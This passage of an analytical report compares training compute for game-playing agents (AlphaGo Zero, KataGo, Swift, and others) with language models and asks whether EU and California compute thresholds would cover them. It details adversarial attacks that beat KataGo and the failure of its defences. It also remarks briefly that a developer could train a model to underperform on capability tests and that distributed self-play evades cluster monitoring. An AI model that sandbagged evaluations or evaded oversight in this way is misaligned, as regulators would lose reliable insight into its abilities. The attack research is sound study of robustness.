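Comparing systems from the same period avoids the conversion. In 2017 the largest game-playing agent used more compute than any language model. By 2020 the largest language model used about as much as that agent. The Stratego agent Ataraxos, from 2025, used about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and the Generals.io agent of 2026 used about 8 × 10^20. A language model trained with 10^26 FLOP used 25,000 times as much as Ataraxos and 125,000 times as much as the Generals.io agent. Stratego and Generals.io may be easier than StarCraft II, but both agents beat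 the best human players they faced, so the gap in training compute between an expert agent for one game and a leading language model has widened.

### How much of a language model's training is reinforcement learning

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word fragment in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers refine it with methods that include reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Post-training resembles the way the six agents learned, so its share of the compute is relevant to the claim about agency.

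That share was small at first. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, says that pretraining once took 90–99% of training compute. OpenAI probably built o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, from GPT-4o by adding less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. According to Epoch AI, spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

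DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly, because DeepSeek applied it directly to a pretrained model. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining.

A small share of a language model's compute is still a lot by the standards of game-playing agents. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so o1's reinforcement learning could have taken up to 3.8 × 10^24, or 12 times AlphaGo Zero's total. R1-Zero's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each word fragment and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments:

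6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A fifth of that is 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero's longer run. Reinforcement learning for each of these two models therefore probably took more compute than the entire training of any of the six agents.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown since. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that reinforcement learning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. If reinforcement learning started at 10% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase would make the two equal, so at that pace it would dominate the total within a few months. Anthropic's disclosure limits the possible amounts for 2026. If a model's training stayed under 10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning took half of that, reinforcement learning used less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP,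 or about 150 times AlphaGo Zero's total.

### What reinforcement learning added

Data from OpenAI and Anthropic make it possible to separate the effects of the two stages to some extent. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so a lower value is better. Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, combines results from many tests of the finished model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives both values for four OpenAI models:

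| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o, mainly through more pretraining. The two reasoning models started from almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but gained 15.5 and 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses.

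The index scores do not completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital notes that the tests used different settings for different models. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which improves their results just as search improves AlphaGo Zero's play. Some of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 therefore comes from extra compute at run time, although reinforcement learning trained o3 to use that compute well.

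These tests mostly measure problem-solving, and a model can answer a science question correctly without pursuing any outcome in a changing environment. A better measure of agency is the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a skilled human would need to do them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in this horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024, and that growth in Epoch AI's own capability index accelerated by 90% in April of that year. Both changes came roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing is only weak evidence that this turn caused the acceleration, since developers were also improving their data, tools and pretrained models.

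Tools account for part of the increase in practical ability. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, turns a language model into a programming agent by giving it access to files and other software, without adding any training compute. A language model with these tools can act over many steps and correct its mistakes when a program fails, which are two of the defining features of goal-directed agency in this report.

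Adding a modest amount of reinforcement learning probably made language models much better agents, but it worked because the models had already learned so much from text. A language model that started reinforcement learning from random weights would almost never produce a correct proof or a working program that could earn a reward. Counting only the reinforcement learning would therefore understate the compute this kind of agency requires. AlphaStar also needed imitation before reinforcement learning, but imitation was probably only about 1% of its training steps, while pretraining took more than 90% of the compute for o1.

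### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to testing the general claim than any test of the six agents does. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, humans could solve all its games, while leading AI models scored under 1%.

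By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup. None of the six agents could attempt the test without further training, since even MuZero needs a separate training run for each game.

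These results show that language models can pursue goals in games they have not seen before. They don't show how much compute that ability requires, because too much else changed between March and November:

- The setup alone moved Astra's score by almost 30 points with no change in training compute.
- Developers had eight months in which to improve their models' reinforcement learning, and could have used practice games similar to those in the test.
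- Models can spend more or less computation on each move, which affects their scores without affecting their training totals.

Typical growth in compute is also small compared with the rise in scores. Training compute growing fivefold a year would have increased by a factor of 2.9 in eight months. Sixfold annual gains in efficiency would have contributed another factor of 3.3. Together, these equal about a tenfold increase in compute, while the best scores rose from under 1% to more than 70%.

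A jump of that size can come from a moderate improvement in the underlying ability. If a game requires 20 correct conclusions in a row, a player that gets each one right 75% of the time will finish 0.3% of games, while one that gets each right 98% of the time will finish 67%.

Measuring the compute requirement would take an experiment like Jones's on Hex, but with language models tested on unseen games. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses historical data to examine how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. The horizon and training compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. The paper's model assumes that algorithmic progress depends partly on investment in compute, so a compute slowdown would slow the horizon's growth too. If that assumption is right, progress on longer and more open-ended tasks has depended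 on rising compute both for larger training runs and for the experiments that produced better methods.

This counts against the general claim for language models, but not against the possibility of a different kind of algorithm. Byrnes's guess of a thousandth of the compute of 2022 language models is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP if we use GPT-4, which finished training that year, as the reference. Rerun used about the same amount to learn to play one restricted version of Dota 2.

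## How these agents behave outside their training conditions

A match against a champion tests an agent in almost the same conditions it trained in. The rules and the map or track are familiar, and the human opponent tries to win by playing well. So winning can't show whether the agent would keep pursuing its goal in situations it never practiced. The most thorough tests of this come from Go, where programs that play badly have beaten superhuman ones. For OpenAI Five, Swift and Sophy, the evidence comes mainly from the games and races they lost.

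### How a weak player beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes attacks on KataGo, an open Go program that learned by self-play. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, entirely on games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would find KataGo's mistakes rather than imitate its play. During its search, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Because the adversary began with random moves, the researchers matched it first with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

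The first adversary trained for 20.4 days on a single V100 GPU, using 0.13% of KataGo's compute. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After KataGo was given a hand-written rule about when it may pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and often changed this estimate only one move before the capture.

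This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Human amateurs beat the adversary that uses this attack, so it can't have won by playing better Go.

Training this adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train the version of KataGo it attacked. Assuming 33% utilisation, that is about 10^21 FLOP if training ran at the chip's 32-bit speed, or up to 8 × 10^21 if it used the low-precision units. The percentage is low because that version had trained for about 30 times as long as the original KataGo. The adversary still used more than four times as much compute as the original KataGo needed to overtake ELF OpenGo.

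Once the attack had been found, a person could use it without any compute. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, without help from a program. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

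Other Go programs have the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either, and human players have used the cyclic attack successfully against both. AlphaGo Zero probably had exploitable weaknesses too. It isn't publicly available, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that another team trained an attacker against a copy of its successor, AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 search steps.

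### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the new network beat the original adversary in all 50 games with only 32 search steps per move. The researchers then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved KataGo. The adversary won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the attack, even when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move.

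Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo, and new attackers beat all of them. The first was KataGo's own training on special positions, which had more than doubled by then. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest attacker and then a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

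| Defender | Attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, special positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, special positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, special positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, special positions | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
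| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attacks are variations on the ring, but in the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. A rule against repeating a position then prevents KataGo from capturing one stone back. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

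The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096. After nine rounds, KataGo lost no more than a few per cent of games to attackers it had already faced, provided it searched a little. But it had learned to stop only particular attacks, and attackers could beat it again by slightly changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that a human who understands the attack finds these variations no harder to defend against.

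Finding a new attack also took much less compute than training the defender, when the defender's total includes KataGo's original training. The gift attacker used 6% as much compute as the KataGo it beat, the last attacker in the nine-round series used 26%, and the new attacker used less than 5%. Within the nine rounds alone, developing attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so training a defender against many more attacks would require a way to generate them with less compute.

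The vision transformer's losses suggest that convolution is not the only cause. KataGo's developer had proposed that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer to about the level of top human players, and it still lost, including 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an agent and its copy misjudge the same positions, so neither exploits the mistake and training doesn't correct it.

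Both Go papers suggest that leagues like AlphaStar's, in which some agents only look for weaknesses in others, may produce more robust players but require more compute. AlphaStar's anonymous games on Battle.net did not test this.

For the narrow claim, this means that the published compute figures cover expert play against ordinary opponents, not resistance to a determined attacker. The KataGo network in the first attack took somewhere between 7 × 10^21 and 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Even if making it robust took a hundred times as much, the total would be at most about a twentieth of 10^26 FLOP. But the experiments don't show that a hundred times as much self-play would be enough, or that any amount would.

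### A handicap match in 2026

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't establish how vulnerable later versions are. A match in Seoul in July 2026 gives some evidence about KataGo's strength in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game heavily after an unexpected early move by KataGo and won the third by 11.5 points.

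According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (Guancha, 2026), Shin started with a two-stone advantage, and in the final game he had five hours to think while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The two stones gave him an initial 18.5-point lead and a nominal 99% chance of winning. Even so, most observers expected him to lose, because KataGo had overwhelmed other professionals with the same advantage. He avoided fights and built secure territory, which is sound conventional play rather than a trick like the ring.

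The world's best human player needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo by playing well, whereas a Go expert using the cyclic attack could beat an earlier version while giving it nine stones. The comparison is rough because the players, versions and time limits differ, but it illustrates how much KataGo's strength depends on whether the opponent steers the game into positions that self-play covered.

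### Defeats of OpenAI Five, Swift and Sophy

OpenAI Five lost 42 of its 7,257 public games to 29 different teams, so at least 13 of the losses were to a team that had already beaten it. At a loss rate of 0.6%, a typical team would win about one game in 170, so some of the repeat winners were probably much stronger than the other teams or had found a weakness they could use again.

OpenAI Five's low loss rate is good evidence that it was strong against a wide range of opponents, but weak evidence that no reliable exploit existed, because the public could play it for only a few days. KataGo's weakness to the cyclic attack apparently went unexploited for about three years, even though enthusiasts and professionals were using the program to practise and analyse games. The public games also did not test OpenAI Five with any of the 100 heroes it had never practised.

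Swift is weak at recovering from physical disturbances such as crashes, although its policy constantly corrects small errors in flight. A human pilot whose drone still works after a crash can take off again and finish the race, but Swift was not trained to do this. Eight of its ten defeats followed a collision.

A change in lighting could also make Swift fail, because its gate detector had learned from images of one arena. If the detector misplaces a gate, the policy receives a wrong position and flies towards the wrong point. The fault is in perception, and more varied training images would probably reduce it.

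Sophy's weakness was that it tended to overtake at the first chance, even when it should have waited. A driver who passes early on a long straight leaves the other car in the slipstream, with enough road left to pass back. A plausible explanation is that Sophy gained reward as soon as it moved ahead of a car, while a penalty for losing the place 20 seconds later would count for only about an eighth as much (with a discount factor of 0.9896 per step, 0.9896^200 ≈ 0.12).

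### Whether these agents are strongly agentic

The case for calling these agents strongly agentic is that they succeed against opponents who resist them. OpenAI Five benefited from learning about consequences thousands of decisions ahead, and it beat teams that were working together to stop it. AlphaStar maintained its rating against players whose strategies it had not encountered. A program that follows a fixed sequence of steps would fail at either game as soon as an opponent did something unexpected.

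KataGo's defeats weaken this case less than the win rates might suggest. While KataGo was losing to the cyclic attack, its network estimated that it was almost certain to win. It misjudged the position, but its moves were still consistent with trying to win. Conjurors and swindlers exploit blind spots in people too, and we don't conclude that the people they fool have no goals.

People usually learn from being fooled, and Tseng and colleagues remark that even novice Go players can easily learn to defend against the cyclic attack. KataGo can lose to it repeatedly because its weights do not change between games. If goal-directed agency requires adjusting when an opponent interferes, KataGo meets the requirement within a game, where its search responds to every move, but not across games. Retraining corrects some of the mistakes, but the developer, not KataGo, notices the problem and acts on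 it.

Another objection is that designers had already solved most of the problems that make pursuing a goal difficult elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero received an exact simulator, an unambiguous score and a list of 362 moves. Being given a goal is perhaps the least important of these, since an engineer can show great initiative in pursuing an aim that an employer chose. The list of moves matters more, because working out the possible actions is a large part of a job such as starting a company. MuZero weakens the objection a little by learning its own model of each game, but people still chose its rewards and actions.

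Sceptics sometimes argue that agency at chess does not imply agency in the world, since superhuman chess programs existed long before superhuman autonomous drones. Swift and MonoRace are now superhuman at drone racing, though both flew courses whose layout they knew in advance. The usual reply to the sceptics is that game-playing agents lack a good model of the world. Tree search works on any problem for which a program can predict the results of its actions, so it might work just as well outside games if a network could make those predictions.

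Both sides can accept the same facts about the six agents and still disagree about whether understanding the world is part of agency. If it is, the agents have only the easier part of agency. Otherwise, they show that pursuing a goal takes little compute once a suitable model or simulator exists, and the general claim then depends on how much compute the model takes.

An agent that reacts quickly and never misses a click can win a real-time game with a plan that would fail for a human, so a victory at StarCraft II or Dota 2 is weaker evidence of planning than a victory at Go. This matters less for AlphaStar, because DeepMind limited its actions, and for Sophy, because it still drove fast with an added delay.

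### A formal measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

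The measure needs a prediction of what an agent with that goal would do, and it shouldn't assume that the agent is perfect. MacDermott and colleagues express the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. For a single decision, this model policy m has the form

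m(action) = e^(β × expected utility of the action) / sum of the same expression over all actions

When β is zero, the model chooses at random. As β increases, it chooses the best action more and more often. The goal-directedness of the real agent is then

MEG = maximum over β of the average of Σ [log m(action) − log(1/n)]

The sum runs over all the agent's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each one, and the average is over what the real agent does.

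Suppose a mouse stands in a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees the cheese and walks towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The model that predicts the mouse best also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2. With natural logarithms, the result is

MEG = 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

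A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that walks at random scores 0. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead give such behaviour a negative score.

One test of the measure used a grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as its actions became more random. An agent that acted optimally also scored lower when the goal area was larger, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. This supports the intuition that beating a champion is strong evidence of aiming to win, because very few policies could do it by accident.

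MEG could test whether the hypothesis "this agent is trying to win" predicts the moves of each of the six agents, and whether it fits one version of an agent better than another in the same game. It could not rank agents across games, because the maximum score is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of available actions. The maximum therefore grows with the length of the game and the number of actions. A Go player that makes 100 moves with 362 options each could score at most about 590, while one Dota 2 hero, with 20,000 decisions and 8,000 options each, could reach about 180,000. This difference comes from the design of the games and does not indicate which agent is more agentic.

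MEG could also help to rule out long horizons. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. An agent that aims for a win in 20 minutes must therefore also appear goal-directed over the next few minutes. A high score over a few minutes doesn't prove that the agent is aiming further ahead, since a racing agent with a horizon of ten seconds could get one too.

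The score depends on which goals the tester considers. If these include taking the agent's own actions, every agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score, because "it wants to do exactly what it does" is a perfect prediction. The score can be misleadingly low if the tester doesn't think of the right goal. It also depends on the situations that occur during the test, so the same KataGo network could score very differently in games against itself and in games against the cyclic adversary. Calculating the score may be impractical for games as large as Go, since the tester has to work out how the model policies would act and run them in the game.

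*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition more fundamentally, arguing that goal-directedness cannot be an objective, measurable property, because any score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. It also finds that researchers who look for goals inside a network have trouble specifying what counts as a goal. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of several interacting agents.

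The criticism applies most strongly to a single number for how agentic a system is. It applies less to a comparison in which the tester fixes the game, the goal and the opponents in advance, since other researchers could repeat it and get the same result. But MEG takes the list of actions and the possible goals as given, so a score from such a comparison would not settle the main disagreement, which is whether an agent can manage without that help.

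## Whether a limit on training compute would have stopped these agents

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or proposal imposes duties or a ban. The thresholds in force in the European Union and California in December 2026 impose duties, and none would have applied to any of the six agents. A ban would have needed a threshold below about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to stop AlphaGo Zero's longer run. It would have needed a threshold below the amount of computation a gaming graphics card performs in half a minute to stop Swift.

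### Thresholds in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act's definition contains no compute figure, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

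The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A 2026 amendment delayed other parts of the Act but not these duties, according to the National Law Review. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

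California's SB 53 sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported the bill, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone misses some capable models, and that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside regulation.

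Two earlier American measures also set a threshold of 10^26 operations. One was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI. The other, California's SB 1047, would also have required the compute to cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

All six agents used less than 10^25 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero's longer run was below that limit by a factor of 25 to 67, and Swift by more than ten orders of magnitude. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar exceed 10^23 FLOP if every operation counts, and MuZero's Go agent and OpenAI Five may too. But none of the agents generates language, or images or video from text, so none meets the EU's criterion. In a nearly identical example, the European Commission says that a model trained only to play chess or video games is out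 of scope even at 10^24 FLOP, three times AlphaGo Zero's total.

The Commission included the type of output as a criterion because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, which makes it useful for many tasks. It chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. AlphaGo Zero passed that figure with only about 46 million parameters because tree search ran the same network so many times during self-play. Its training compute therefore indicates little about how much knowledge it stores.

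The criterion allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller model can still count as general-purpose if it performs many tasks well. The European Commission can also impose the systemic-risk duties on a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, according to its *General FAQ*. Neither exception would cover a MuZero network that plays one game.

### How much of an agent's compute the EU would count

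The guidelines use two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts. For the 10^25 test, a company counts nearly all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including forward passes that generate private training data, even if it later discards some of that data.

AlphaGo Zero's total training compute differs by a factor of about 500 depending on which definition is used. The narrower definition most naturally excludes self-play, because self-play generates training data but does not itself change any weights.

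| Agent | All operations (FLOP) | Weight updates only (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 1.5 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^20 |
| MuZero, Go | 3 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^20 |
| AlphaStar, whole league | 1.2 × 10^23 to 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^23 |
| OpenAI Five | 9 × 10^22 to 1.2 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 |

On the narrower count, AlphaGo Zero used less than a hundredth of 10^23 FLOP, and only AlphaStar reaches that level. It does so only if its league is treated as one model. The league trained 12 separate networks, and dividing the updates equally gives about 10^22 FLOP for each. Under the guidelines, companies can leave out auxiliary models, such as those that estimate future reward, and DeepMind could have argued that the league's nine exploiters were auxiliary too.

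Companies can also leave out experiments that only taught the researchers something, so Sophy's total would not include Sony AI's failed trials. The compute from OpenAI Five's ten months of redesigns would count, because OpenAI carried the trained weights from each version to the next, and the guidelines include the compute behind any inherited weights.

### How low a ban would have to be

Some proposed treaties would go further and ban training above a fixed amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents an early draft, co-written by Andrea Miotti. A more recent proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and prohibit research that advances towards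 superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement and describes a possible path to adoption.

The training compute estimates show which agents a cap at a given level would have stopped, assuming that the cap covers every kind of AI and counts all operations.

| Cap (FLOP) | Runs it would have stopped | Runs it would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | None | All six agents |
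| 10^23 | AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run and AlphaStar, and possibly OpenAI Five and MuZero on Go | AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, Rerun |
| 10^22 | The runs above, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run and Rerun | KataGo's original run, the Stratego agent Ataraxos |
| 10^20 | The runs above and MuZero's Atari agents | Sophy, Braun's chess agent |
| 10^18 | The runs above | Swift, the multi-drone racers |

A cap of 10^23 FLOP would have barely limited the agents' skill, since Rerun beat OpenAI Five with less than 2 × 10^22. A cap of 10^22 would have stopped AlphaGo Zero shortly before it overtook the program that beat Lee Sedol. KataGo reached a very high level two years later with about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, but its developer built on methods that DeepMind had developed in larger runs. The lower cap might therefore have delayed superhuman Go by more than two years.

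Any fixed cap on training compute becomes weaker as methods improve. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue that greater efficiency lets more people afford a given level of performance and gives the largest developers better performance for the same money. Developers with the most compute therefore usually stay ahead and discover new abilities first, but they lose that lead where performance has a ceiling, as in Hex.

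### Why monitoring large clusters would miss Swift

At 33% utilisation, the RTX 3090 that trained Swift would need about 270 years to perform 10^23 operations and 27,000 years to perform 10^25. A developer would need roughly 4,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips to reach 10^25 in three months. A cluster that size is hard to hide because someone has to buy the chips, house them and power them. Cloud companies also record how long customers use their chips for billing. MIRI's proposed agreement would track AI chips and verify how they are used.

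Swift's 50-minute training run left its gaming card idle most of the time, and an hour of ordinary gaming could easily involve more arithmetic. A monitor would need a threshold of around 10^14 FLOP to detect Swift's training by its scale, and the same card can pass that threshold in about nine seconds. Sophy's training is only a little easier to detect, since an RTX 3090 could perform 3 × 10^18 operations in three days. Officials could find runs like these only by inspecting the software on private computers.

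Self-play also makes some much larger runs difficult to detect. Practice games don't depend on one another, so a developer can run them on many separate machines and send only the results to a central computer. Volunteers trained Leela Zero this way. The games consist of forward passes, like those a finished model runs for its users, so an inspector who looked only for weight updates would have missed most of AlphaGo Zero's machines.

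### Limits on agency itself

Swift shows that an agent can pursue a goal skilfully with negligible compute. One response is to regulate agency directly, as Boddy and Joseph propose for agents built on language models. They treat agency as separate from intelligence, and would measure goal persistence, independent operation (how far a system proceeds without asking a human) and preference rigidity (how consistently it keeps the same preferences across tasks).

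Researchers would train probes, which are simple classifiers, to read each property from the network's internal activity. Other probes would supply directions along which the system could shift that activity:

h ← h + αv

In this formula, h is the activity at one layer, v is the direction for one property, and α is the size of the shift. A controller would adjust α until the first probe showed the chosen level, on a scale from −1 to 1. Regulators could then require tests before release, set stricter limits for uses such as critical infrastructure, and ban systems above a ceiling. Boddy and Joseph pattern the ceiling after proposed compute caps, and acknowledge that their approach still needs to be tested empirically.

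The six agents are better evidence for the premise of this proposal than for its remedy. All of them act without human help and pursue a single goal, so they would probably score high on all three properties, yet a program that plays Go endangers nobody. A single limit might ban AlphaGo Zero while permitting a language-model agent that could do far more harm. Setting different limits for different uses would avoid this, but an agent's use would then matter at least as much as its measured agency.

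Compute also has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training, while a probe needs a network that has already learned something. Anyone with the weights could also run the network without the correction. But regulators can enforce a limit on agency when a company sells a product or flies a drone in public, even if they knew nothing about its training. For an agent like Swift, that is probably the only time they could act.

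### Compute as a first filter

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends thresholds as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with compute used to choose which models to test for what they can do. Compute suits this first step because outsiders can verify it after training, and because a large total usually means that the developer can afford to comply. Tests of ability correspond more closely to risk, but they have no common standard and cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent. A developer could also train a model to do badly on them.

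On this view, the thresholds did not fail by leaving out the six agents, because lawmakers designed them for large general models whose abilities are hard to predict. The agents are consistent with this defence, and they also show why a filter needs criteria besides compute. In 2017, a rule based only on a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have selected just AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

Some narrow systems are dangerous, which weakens the defence. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, it found tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues, who warn that similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons. Biden's order tried to address this with a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained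 mainly on biological sequences, but AlphaFold's training compute was a thousand times smaller. A special threshold for drones would have to be lower still, so rules on sale and use are more practical.

### Abilities that training compute does not capture

According to Epoch AI, developers increasingly improve the general models that thresholds do target in ways that a simple compute total misses or undervalues. One is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Another is training on text that other models have written. Generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining. The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data towards the 10^25 threshold, but not the compute used to train the larger model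 in distillation.

AlphaGo Zero shows that run-time compute and stored data can both add to what a network can do. Longer searches can make up for less training, as they did in Hex, so developers could respond to a cap on training compute by using more compute at run time. Someone who already had AlphaGo Zero's practice games could in principle train a similar network with a five-hundredth of the original compute. But the six agents never trained on large bodies of text, so they provide no evidence on how much reasoning training adds to a language model.

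A limit based on how well a model predicts text would have a similar gap. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning after pretraining does not affect this measure. An agent such as Swift has no pretraining loss at all.

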